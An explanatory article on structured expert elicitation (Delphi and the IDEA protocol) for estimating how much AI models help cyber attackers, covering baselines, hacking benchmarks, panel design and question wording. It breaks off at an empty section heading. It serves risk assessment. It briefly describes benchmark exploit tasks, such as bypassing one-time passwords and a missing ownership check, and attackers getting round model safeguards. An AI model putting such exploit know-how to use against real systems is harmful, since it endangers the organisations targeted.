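# Structured expert elicitation for estimating how much AI raises cyber attackers' capability

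## What AI uplift to attackers means and why experts are asked to estimate it

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, questioning and combining experts' numerical judgments. Risk analysts use it to estimate quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance that a nuclear plant's containment fails in a severe accident. Since 2025, researchers have used it to estimate how much AI systems raise the capability of cyber attackers. AI companies and government institutes already test new models on hacking tasks, but a test score measures what a model can do in the test. People deciding whether to release a model, or how to regulate it, want to know how many more attacks will succeed and how much damage they will do. For now, estimating these effects from test scores depends largely on expert judgment.

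In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help a criminal group attack a large American company. In the scenario, the group has used targeted phishing emails to get into the company's network and wants to develop malware and install it there. Without AI, it would succeed one time in four. The experts had to estimate how often it would succeed with help from a model that can solve Unbreakable, a hacking-competition task that took the fastest human team 123 minutes. The contestant has to make a Python program run a command despite restrictions on what can be typed into it. Testing the model on more tasks like this would not settle the question, because the answer also depends on the group's skill, the company's defenders and how closely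 writing malware resembles the task.

### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is the increase in what attackers achieve with an AI system compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the level of attacker success or harm without that system's help, here 25%. It has to be stated because it determines how large an increase is in relative terms. An increase of ten percentage points makes successful attacks 1.4 times as frequent if the baseline is 25%, but eleven times as frequent if it is 1%.

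Researchers also differ over what "without AI" should mean. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report on nine attack scenarios, uses a baseline of attackers who have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the study's easiest test task. The baseline figures come from threat intelligence, government and police statistics, and past cases, and much of this evidence dates from before attackers widely used AI. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses a baseline in which AI improves no further. Whatever AI had already added by 2025 therefore counts as uplift in the first report but as part of the baseline in the second, and any comparison of their figures has to allow for this.

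Baselines are partly judgment too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to the nine-scenario report, describes a small check on them. A cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve baseline probabilities, three of which the researchers had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and objected to all three. This offers some reassurance about gross errors, but the check used only one reviewer and gives little idea of how many moderate errors would be missed.

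The nine-scenario report distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is an increase in the probability that an attack succeeds, which is what the malware question is about. Volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks. A fraudster who can write ten times as many phishing emails has gained it even if each email is no more convincing. Target uplift is the ability to go after larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. It may not show up in the other figures, since a gang that moves from small firms to large ones may succeed less often and still do more damage. To look for it, Murray and colleagues built some of their scenarios in pairs that had the same kind of attacker and the same method but differed in the size of the victim.

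### The tests, the attack steps and the attackers

Most of the test scores in these studies come from capture-the-flag tasks, in which the contestant finds a vulnerability (a software flaw an attacker can use) and exploits it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 of these tasks from four professional-level competitions. They fall into six categories, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). In one task, the contestant must get past a login page protected by one-time passwords. The supplied files leak a username and password, and a careless comparison in the code lets an intruder skip the one-time password. An AI agent works on the task by typing commands into a Linux machine and reading the output. It scores 1 if it produces the flag and 0 if not.

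Cybench is useful for elicitation because it measures task difficulty. For each task it records the first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Researchers can therefore show experts tasks ordered by difficulty and ask what follows if a model can solve those up to a given level. In the original tests, first solve time also tracked difficulty for models. Without hints, no model solved a task with a time above 11 minutes, and most attempts at tasks at or below 11 minutes succeeded. The measure is still noisy, since a task may take long simply because it is tedious, and the time is the fastest team's rather than a typical team's.

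*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is closer to working software, using 25 real open-source systems with 40 flaws for which organisations had paid outside researchers bounties of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw yields three tasks: detect it without being told where it is, exploit it given a description, and patch it. One of the systems, a platform for AI developers called Lunary, let any user delete another user's project because the code never checked who was making the request. To pass the detection task, an agent can write an attack that works on the flawed version and fails on a repaired one. BountyBench has no human solve times, and bounty size proved a poor guide to difficulty. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model rank the tasks in several ways, combined the rankings, and asked an expert to check part of the result.

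Studies also need to divide an attack into steps, and most do so with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a knowledge base drawn from real-world observations, and MITRE promotes it as a common language for defenders. Its main division is between tactics, which are an attacker's objectives, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. The version in the nine-scenario report has 14 tactics, including initial access, privilege escalation, lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others in the same network) and exfiltration (removing stolen data). A real attack may skip some tactics, repeat others, and take them out of order. To simplify estimation, Murray and colleagues keep only the tactics that a scenario requires, treat each as pass or fail, and assume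 that the attacker must pass every one.

Attackers differ widely in capability, and an AI model that greatly helps a hobbyist may add little to what an intelligence service can already do. The usual scale for ranking attackers comes from the policy research institute RAND, which devised five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, for a report on protecting AI models from theft (RAND, 2024). RAND presented the levels as thresholds along a continuum. The table follows Halstead and Righetti's version of the definitions.

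| Level | Roughly comparable to | Budget up to | Typical of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional security experience, working for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, working for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, working for several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies |
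| OC4 | 100 people from several relevant professions, working for a year, with state resources | $10 million | States such as North Korea and Iran |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | $1 billion | The United States, China, Russia |

Strictly, the levels classify operations rather than actors, since a state capable of OC5 operations can also run a cheap OC1 operation. Researchers still use "an OC3 actor" to mean one whose best operations reach OC3.

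### Why uplift is seldom measured directly

The obvious way to measure uplift is to run a trial in which some people have AI and others don't, and compare how far they get. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) did this at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Their trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI, and the paper was published at the end of May. In June, the same team's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reported that newer AI agents could solve each of the trial's challenges in under an hour with little guidance. The trial is still good evidence about people using the chatbots of 2025, but it was already of limited use as a guide to the models on sale when it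 was published.

Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that trials take a lot of resources, and that their evidence is tied to particular models and soon goes out of date. Researchers also cannot recruit working ransomware gangs or let volunteers attack a live company, so they use stand-ins for both attacker and victim. These trials provide evidence about efficacy and speed, but they don't directly measure how many people would take up attacking if it became easier, or how many more victims each would try.

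Records of real attacks have the opposite weakness. The attackers are genuine, but nobody observes what they would have achieved without AI. The AI developer Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found AI in use for all 14 ATT&CK tactics. This is good evidence of adoption, but it does not establish uplift, because some of those attackers would have managed with older tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely let analysts confidently attribute a trend to AI rather than to something else.

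Benchmark scores, by contrast, are plentiful, because benchmarks are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them on the next model. But it is hard to tell what a score implies for real attacks, a problem that Murray and colleagues call the "inference gap" in their malware pilot.

Scores can overstate or understate the danger. Several differences between tests and real attacks suggest that they overstate it. Every Cybench task comes with a script proving that it can be solved, whereas a real attacker often does not know whether there is a way in. Zhang and colleagues grant that a capture-the-flag task usually exercises one skill, while a real operation may chain several flaws together, but they maintain that well-chosen tasks are effective proxies for real hacking. Sperisen and colleagues point out that such tasks also lack defenders who notice the intruder and respond. *LLM Cyber Evaluations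 Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, a 2025 paper, adds that practical constraints may keep attackers from using an ability that a model has shown. Scores can also understate the danger, because testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. Outside parties have reportedly got more from some models than pre-release tests had shown, by adding software that lets the model use tools and work in steps.

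Even an accurate score of a model's ability may be hard to act on. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) gives the example of a high score in reverse engineering, from which a defender cannot directly work out what to buy or which procedures to change. Murray and colleagues conclude that "building more CTFs won't help" (capture-the-flag challenges). They would prefer tests that more closely resemble real attacks, and research into why experts disagree about the value of existing tests. Until such evidence exists, each expert who turns a score into a probability has to use judgment to bridge the inference gap. The spread of their answers gives a rough idea of how uncertain that judgment is, though a panel can agree and still be wrong.

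### Where structured elicitation came from

Analysts in other fields faced the same combination of high stakes and missing data long ago. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on replacing human panels with language models, traces the core principles of the Delphi method to a 1963 article by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND. In Delphi, experts estimate separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise. Dalkey and Helmer asked their panel how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount, which is also a question about an attacker's capability that no one could settle by experiment.

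Delphi has since spread into cybersecurity, often for questions without numerical answers. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) presents as a model a study in which 20 security practitioners needed three rounds to agree on the main problems in social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) and on countermeasures. The same review considers a one-shot survey the weak version of the design because the experts never respond to one another's opinions. According to the review, Delphi can support a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". This limit applies equally when the panel's output is a probability.

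Elicitation's best-known use in engineering is in the nuclear industry. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, a study of severe accident risks at five American power plants, which used expert panels to estimate quantities that operating experience and computer models could not settle. Murray and colleagues cite nuclear practice as a precedent for their work on AI. This precedent supports the procedure more than the accuracy of the results, because a reactor's design stays largely fixed while the experts deliberate, whereas attackers adapt and AI models change within months.

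A year after NUREG-1150, Roger Cooke's book *Experts in Uncertainty* described what is now called Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by how well they do on questions whose answers the analyst knows. In 2017, Anca Hanea and colleagues described the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which modifies Delphi. Experts make private estimates, discuss their reasons, and make private estimates again, and then the estimates are combined mathematically. The protocol suits panels that meet online, and both the malware pilot and the nine-scenario report follow it.

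The main studies that apply expert judgment, or a simulation of it, to AI and cyber attacks are recent:

- March 2025: Murray and colleagues publish the malware pilot, on a single step of an attack on a large company.
- March 2025: *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* appears, with expert judgments of which attack steps consume the most resources.
- July 2025 to January 2026: Halstead and Righetti survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, about computer worms. Their report follows in 2026.
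- December 2025: Murray and colleagues publish the nine-scenario report, with a human panel for one ransomware scenario and language models as estimators across the scenarios.
- February 2026: *Scalable Delphi* examines panels made up entirely of language models.

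## How the rounds work in Delphi and the IDEA protocol

In both Delphi and the IDEA protocol, experts answer alone, see how the others answered, and answer again. The two differ in how freely experts may talk between rounds and in whether the organisers want them to end up agreeing.

### A classical Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* lists the core principles of the older method as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Details vary, but a typical Delphi that asks for a number runs like this:

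1. The coordinator recruits people who know the subject, usually without telling them who else is taking part.
2. Everyone receives the same briefing on the scenario, the terms and the form.
3. Each expert sends in an estimate with written reasons, without consulting the others.
4. The coordinator sends back an anonymous summary. It typically gives the median, the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and the arguments for high and low figures.
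5. The experts revise their estimates in private, or leave them as they are. The coordinator often asks those who remain far from the rest to explain why.
6. The coordinator repeats steps 4 and 5 until a stopping rule applies.

Suppose the question is how often a criminal group would get its malware to work with help from a certain AI model. One expert has answered 60% and learns that the median answer is 35%. The summary also contains an argument she had not considered, that the victim's monitoring software would catch most of what the model writes. She may lower her estimate to 45%, or she may keep it at 60% and reply that the group can test its malware against the same software beforehand. In the next round, the other experts read her reply without knowing who wrote it.

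The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, often two or three. Some coordinators instead stop when the answers hardly change between rounds, or when their spread falls below a preset limit. A limit on the spread keeps the rounds going while experts disagree, so some may move toward the median just to finish. The spread is then a poor guide to how uncertain the answer is. Stopping when the answers are stable avoids this problem because the rounds can end while experts still disagree.

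Anonymity is meant to keep rank and reputation out of the estimates. A 2015 review, *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*, lists reduced social pressure as a major strength of Delphi over other group methods. However, anonymity also means that experts can communicate only through the coordinator's summaries. If two of them have understood the question differently, it may take a whole round for anyone to notice, and sometimes nobody does.

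### What the IDEA protocol changes

IDEA keeps Delphi's rounds of private estimates and adds a discussion between rounds. The protocol grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives the fullest instructions. It describes a team with a coordinator, a facilitator, an analyst and a "problem owner", meaning whoever needs the answers, though one person may fill several of these roles. Before the panel starts, at least two subject experts, ideally from outside it, check the draft questions for ambiguity. The organisers then explain the procedure in an opening call. They ask panel members not to discuss the questions with one another yet, though they may consult anyone else.

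In the "investigate" stage, the experts research the questions and send in their first estimates. This takes about two weeks by email, plus another week or two for latecomers. The analyst checks the estimates for mistakes, such as a proportion entered instead of a percentage. Then, for each question, the analyst graphs every expert's range and best guess under a code name, next to the group average.

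The "discuss" stage starts from these graphs. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion can take place in a workshop, on a call or by email. Workshops tend to get more commitment from participants but cost more. Email suits busy people in different countries but leaves some conversations unresolved. Each expert then makes a second and final estimate in private. The analyst combines these estimates mathematically, usually by taking a plain average, and sends the result to the experts for approval.

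IDEA has no stopping rule because there are always two rounds. More importantly, nobody pushes the experts to agree. According to Hemming and colleagues, the discussion is meant to clear up wording, share evidence and get people to think critically. An expert who has heard every argument and still believes 60% should write 60%. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Union for Conservation of Nature both ask their expert groups to reach consensus, with little advice on how to do so. IDEA doesn't need consensus because it averages the answers at the end. The guide advises publishing the individual second-round answers beside the average so that any remaining disagreement stays visible.

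### The four-part question

An IDEA form does not simply ask for a number. The wording below is close to that of Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, which is a guide for people designing trials of treatments for rare diseases:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

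Experts who give a best guess first tend to anchor on it and set their limits close to either side of it. Asking for the lowest plausible value first makes them think of reasons why an attack might fail even with AI, and asking for the highest next makes them think of reasons why it might succeed, before they give a best guess. The word "plausible" is meant to discourage useless limits such as 0% and 100%.

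The fourth question lets experts choose their own confidence level. More usually, the analyst fixes the level and asks, for example, for a range that is 90% likely to contain the truth. Many people find that hard, and their ranges are generally too narrow. In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found less overconfidence when experts chose their own level and the analyst adjusted the ranges afterwards. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge this is counter-intuitive. A possible explanation is that people find it easier to admit they are only 60% sure of a range they have already given than to widen it until they are 90% sure. The form rules out answers below 50% because they would mean the truth is more likely to lie outside the range than inside it, which is rarely what the expert believes.

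Since everyone picks a different confidence level, the ranges are not comparable until the analyst converts them to a common one, usually 80% or 90%. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and common level S, the formulas are:

rescaled lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

rescaled upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

An expert might give a best guess of 45% and a range of 30% to 70%, with 60% confidence in that range. To convert the range to 80% confidence, the analyst keeps the best guess fixed and multiplies the distance from it to each limit by 80/60, or about 1.33. The distance to the lower limit grows from 15 points to 20, which moves that limit to 25%. The distance to the upper limit grows from 25 points to about 33, which moves that limit to about 78%.

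The method is crude, partly because a person's uncertainty may not grow in a straight line. It can also give limits above 100%. If another expert has a best guess of 80%, a range of 60% to 95% and a confidence of 50%, the formula puts the upper limit at 104%, and the analyst has to cut it back to 100%. Hemming and colleagues defend the formula as a way to draw comparable graphs for the discussion, where they found that fitting a proper probability distribution made little visible difference. Experts who think the stretched range misrepresents them can change it in the second round. The form also doesn't specify whether the "best estimate" is a mean, a median or the single most likely value. That does little harm in a discussion, but it matters when an analyst uses the answers in a larger calculation.

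For the probability of a single event, the guide recommends leaving out the fourth question, because it would ask experts how confident they are in a degree of belief, which few people know how to interpret. In their cyber work, Murray and colleagues ask all four questions about every risk factor (a quantity in the model of an attack), including the chances that individual steps succeed. Whether this confuses experts depends on how they read the question. The fourth question makes sense if 45% means that 45 out of 100 such attempts would work, because an expert can be more or less sure of that frequency. It is confusing if 45% means how strongly the expert expects one particular attack to work. The guide's advice to ask about frequencies wherever possible is therefore especially useful here.

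### Evidence that feedback and discussion help

The broadest evidence on Delphi is still Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of experiments, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups did better than the averaged answers of people who had no contact with each other in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with groups that simply met and talked, they did better five times, worse once and equally well twice. These counts don't show how large the improvement was. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. They also warned that the laboratory versions of Delphi differed from the original idea in important ways, which makes the results hard to generalise.

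Much of the early testing of IDEA took place in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency launched in 2011. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that the method did well on geopolitical questions compared with an equally weighted average and a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Hemming and colleagues cite research from the tournament in which adding a single discussion stage to a standard Delphi made answers more accurate. Outside the tournament, *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using IDEA could accurately predict which research findings would replicate.

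A study of the Great Barrier Reef shows in more detail what each step contributes. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people 14 questions about the coming months, such as the number of starfish that divers would count on one reef and the wind speed at another. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups and ran everything by email over five weeks. Fifty-eight people completed both rounds. Real measurements later became available for 13 of the questions.

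To compare errors across such different questions, they rescaled the answers to each question so that the lowest best guess was 0 and the highest was 1. The error on a question is |log₁₀((x + 1)/(b + 1))|, where x is the true value and b is the best guess, both on that scale. A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible answer scores about 0.3. The table shows average errors over all the questions.

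| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median group (5 to 9 people, averaged) | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| All 58 people, averaged | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Averaging and revising both reduced error, but averaging helped more. In the first round, before any discussion, the median group's error was about a quarter lower than the median individual's. The second round cut the groups' error by about another eighth. The groups' 80% ranges also became better calibrated. They contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, without getting wider overall, although with 13 questions this amounts to only one more correct range per group.

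Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical participant who revised moved closer to the truth on two-thirds of their changes. Only 52% of the changes in the group averages were improvements, which is hardly better than chance. Most groups still became more accurate overall, so their gains in accuracy must have been larger than their losses.

Part of the benefit came from catching mistakes. Two of the 14 questions turned out to be ambiguous despite careful checking, and the researchers clarified them between rounds. On the starfish question, one participant apologised for having written 60 and corrected it to 0.6. The practical guide uses one group's answers to the same question as its worked example. The group's average fell from 10.16 starfish to 0.32 after three people revised their estimates, and the true figure was 0.14. A median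 would have been close to the truth even before the discussion, because all but one of the group had started at 0.50 or lower. The discussion gave the group a chance to find out whether the outlier had made a mistake or knew something the others didn't.

The reef study had no control group that revised without feedback or discussion, so some of the improvement may have come simply from thinking again, although participants said the graphs helped them see where they had misread a question. The result is also hard to apply to AI, because the reef questions had answers within months and concerned quantities that people had been measuring for years. A question about an attacker using a hypothetical model may never have an observable answer. The studies are a good reason to prefer a structured panel to an informal one, but we can't infer from them how accurate a panel on AI uplift will be.

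### Herding, dominant speakers and dropout

Letting experts talk brings back some of the pressures that Delphi was designed to remove. Other research has linked group discussion to overconfidence, and to answers that become more alike without becoming more accurate. The reef study found little sign of this, as its participants changed a median of only three of their 13 best guesses. But they exchanged written comments by email through a facilitator. A live meeting, where people hear who is speaking and how sure they sound, may well be different. When Murray and colleagues split the panel of their malware pilot into two discussion groups, each group converged on its own line of reasoning. The experts in each group may have persuaded each other, but with a single group nobody would have known that the same evidence could lead a panel to reason differently.

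IDEA protects against herding mainly by keeping the final answer private, so an expert can stay quiet in the meeting and still disagree on the form. The graphs use code names for a similar reason. Jiang and colleagues want the facilitator to stop dominant personalities from taking over the discussion, and they keep the individual plots anonymous so that seniority does not affect how people judge an estimate. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, an IDEA study of AI and human enhancement with 33 participants, also kept scores anonymous in both rounds. Anonymity is harder to maintain on a small panel, because anyone who defends an outlying estimate aloud more or less reveals that it is theirs.

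Experts can also herd toward information the organisers gave them. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues suspected that some participants had anchored on the past data in the questionnaire, and a few seem to have just extended the trend. They thought this may have worked fairly well here, but question how such experts would do if conditions departed sharply from the past. They advise holding background data back until after the first round. Jiang and colleagues send out a file of evidence beforehand, partly to save time in the session. Murray and colleagues also supply context at the start, including base rates and similar past cases. They can hardly avoid giving the baseline, because uplift has no meaning without one. But they are asking about a break with the past, so anchoring on historical figures is a serious danger.

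News can have a similar effect. While the reef panel was working, the media began to report widespread coral bleaching, and estimates on the bleaching question typically rose, even though many of the reports were about a different part of the reef. If an AI panel runs for a month, a new model or a publicised attack could easily appear between its two rounds. A facilitator can at least ask panellists whether they revised their estimates because of an argument or because of the news.

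Eighteen of the 76 reef participants (24%) dropped out after the first round, mostly because they were too busy. Dropout can distort a result if the people who leave hold different views from those who stay, because the panel will appear to have converged when the dissenters have only left. In this case, those who left had been as accurate in the first round as those who stayed. Those who stayed and revised their answers became more accurate, so including the leavers' first-round answers in the final average made it slightly less accurate. Hemming and colleagues recommend excluding such answers and recruiting enough people to allow for dropout.

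### Panel size and the choice of experts

The practical guide suggests 10 to 20 participants, because a panel gains little accuracy beyond about 6 to 12. Likewise, in the reef results, averaging all 58 people's answers was no more accurate than the typical group of five to nine. Adding people cancels out more of the individual errors but does not reduce an error that everyone shares. For example, if the whole field misjudges how closely hacking competitions resemble real attacks, a panel of 50 will too.

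Choosing the right people is harder than choosing how many to include. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate and best-calibrated participants were not the ones their peers had recommended. The clearest difference was between men and women. Men's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time and women's 81%, partly because the women gave wider ranges, yet participants had nominated 85 men as experts and only 37 women. Hemming and colleagues conclude that organisers should admit anyone who understands the questions and then aim for varied backgrounds. Nobody has run an equivalent test for AI and cybersecurity, where understanding the questions takes much more knowledge. An expert has to know both how attacks work and what solving a given benchmark task implies about a model's other abilities.

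### What the procedure costs in cyber work

People who can do both are scarce. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the human panel on their ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. They call this a convenience sample, meaning they took the people they could get. Jiang and colleagues warn that people eager to join an elicitation may have stronger opinions than their peers, and advise recording why others refuse.

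The workload helps explain the refusals. Experts had to estimate each of the ransomware model's ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of the four numbers described above and a written rationale, so over two rounds each expert gave 400 numbers for a single attack scenario. The practical guide recommends at most 20 to 30 questions over two to six weeks, and no more than 15 to 20 in a day when people meet in person. Five estimates of the same factor at rising capability levels take less work than five unrelated questions, so the comparison is a little unfair. Even so, Murray and colleagues put the workload at up to a month of part-time work for one model of an attack. Preparation takes another two weeks to four months, according to the guide.

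Murray and colleagues adapted the procedure to make the workload manageable for the experts, who completed both rounds in their own time and met only for an online workshop in between, led by superforecasters. Because domain experts may have little practice thinking about probabilities, the method also provides forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises. When there are too many questions, the practical guide suggests dividing them among several groups, but Murray and colleagues kept one group for the whole model because estimating one factor helps with the next.

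They also saved effort by not asking about any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, reasoning that AI could add little there. This is fair for a single step, because going from 85% to certainty makes success only 1.18 times as likely. But the model multiplies the steps' probabilities of success together. If an attack had three such steps, each at 85%, perfecting all three would make the whole attack 1.6 times as likely to succeed, and the estimates would include none of that increase.

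A panel can be much quicker. The malware pilot's organisers ran both rounds for five questions in a two-hour online workshop, but they listed the short deliberation time as a limitation. By contrast, Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates to cover all nine of their attack scenarios, far more than they could ask of a human panel, so they used language models to produce them.

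## How the question is worded, and the 2025 malware pilot

Private estimates and careful discussion help only if the experts are all estimating the same thing. This is hard to ensure in questions about AI uplift, because the attack and the AI model are usually both hypothetical and each expert has to imagine the missing details. If one expert pictures a gang with months to prepare and another pictures a gang with a week, their estimates will differ even if they agree about what AI can do.

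### The parts of an uplift question

SaferAI, the organisation behind the malware pilot and the later cyber studies, gives a template for these questions in its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Experts estimate the probability that a given attacker could carry out a given ATT&CK technique against a given target, with access to a language model that can solve Cybench tasks up to a given difficulty. The template doesn't specify a deadline, the kind of access or the success rate without AI, so two experts could assume different ones. A complete question therefore has at least seven parts. The table lists them and shows what the pilot's organisers told the experts and what they left open.

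| Part of the question | What the pilot's organisers specified | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A cybercrime group that has already got into the network by targeted phishing | How skilled it is, including at using language models |
| Target and its defences | A company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms | How good the defences are |
| Time allowed | Nothing | Whether the group has days or months |
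| Access to the model | Full use of its capabilities, in any form | How likely the group is to get such access |
| Baseline | 25% success without a language model | Whether the experts believed the figure |
| Capability condition | A particular Cybench task is the hardest that the model can solve | Whether it solves the task once or reliably |
| Quantity asked for | The probability that the group succeeds in creating malware | Whether success includes installing the malware undetected |

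The experts noticed several of these gaps during the workshop and asked how well defended the company was, how good the average cybercrime group is at using language models, and how much time the group had. Murray and colleagues concluded that scenarios need much more detail. A question about one company with known security defences is easier to answer than a question about large companies in general, but the answer covers less of the total risk. The SaferAI post lists this trade-off among its open problems.

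Defences are especially hard to account for in questions about future models, because defenders will have AI too. SaferAI's risk models hold defences constant while the attackers' AI improves. An expert who expects companies to use the same AI to catch intruders has to set that belief aside, and will probably do so only if the question states the assumption. The effect of defenders' AI could also vary between targets. The post gives the example of small infrastructure operators, which are likely to adopt new AI more slowly than their attackers.

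The pilot's organisers asked how likely the group was to succeed if it could use everything the model can do, whether by getting round the model's safeguards or by obtaining a copy of the model. They didn't ask how likely the group was to get that access. This makes the question easier, but the answer is not a forecast. If a group would succeed 60% of the time with full access, but only half of such groups had it, the overall success rate would be halfway between 60% and the 25% baseline, or 42.5%. Access also includes whatever software surrounds the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) defines the thing to be assessed as the whole AI system, with its tools and interfaces. The pilot let the experts assume any set-up, from a plain chatbot upwards, so they may have assumed different ones.

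The pilot's experts interpreted the question in different ways. It mentioned only creating the malware, while the step in the full scenario was developing and deploying it. Spreading through the company's network was a separate, later step, but one expert's written reasons for a high estimate included the AI model's usefulness for "spreading inside the network". If the experts on the next step had also counted that benefit, the full model would have included it twice. In the later ransomware study, Murray and colleagues asked experts to assume that the previous step had succeeded and to give one probability covering every use of a tactic during the attack. This wording matters because an attacker may have to move between machines several times, and an expert who estimated the chance of a single move succeeding would give too high a figure. A question about ransom payments in that study still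 turned out to be ambiguous.

The capability condition is the part of the question specific to AI. Murray and colleagues state it as a benchmark task so that the estimates can be reused. When a new model comes out, an analyst can test it, find the hardest task on the list that it completes and look up the matching probability. Halstead and Righetti instead asked experts to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled actors to develop a certain class of exploit. Researchers can also ask what would follow from a given result in a hypothetical trial. These conditions are closer to real attacks, but a benchmark alone can't show whether a new model meets them.

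### Choosing the baseline

The same beliefs about AI can produce very different uplift figures. Suppose an expert thinks a group would succeed 25% of the time with no AI, 35% with the models already on sale and 40% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points (a ratio of 1.6) compared with no AI, but only 5 points (a ratio of 1.14) compared with the models on sale.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the two choices pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of AI developers' safety policies found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

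The policies also use other baselines. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model as possible baselines. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI used more than one baseline. It defined a threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons by comparison with the tools available in 2021, and its framework also allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

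A post-AI baseline suits a developer deciding whether to release one more model. If attackers can already get equivalent help elsewhere, withholding the model may achieve little. Williams and colleagues accept that this argument is intuitively reasonable but doubt that its conditions usually hold. The argument fails if harm grows with the number of people using unsafe models, or if attackers can do more with two models together than with either alone. The developer also needs to know how capable a competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, which outsiders can rarely establish.

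The more serious objection is that small increases add up. Suppose a developer's rule is to release any model that adds no more than 5 percentage points to the success rate, compared with the models already available. Four such releases could raise the rate from 25% to 45% without any of them breaking the rule. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected across the industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth. That would happen if the rule let each release raise the previous level of risk by a fixed percentage. At 10% per release, risk would more than double in eight releases.

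Ratios can also mislead by hiding how large an increase is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. It also points out that even "current AI systems" is an unclear baseline, because it may or may not include the company's own earlier models.

Each baseline has a practical drawback. Attackers have used AI for years, so recent crime statistics no longer describe pre-AI conditions. A post-AI baseline changes with every model release. A panel can instead ask experts for the success rate in each condition (no AI, the models on sale at a stated date, and the hypothetical model), and the analyst can subtract to find the uplift over either baseline. This takes one more estimate per question, but the analyst can also see whether two experts disagree about the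 new model or about the starting point.

### How the pilot worked

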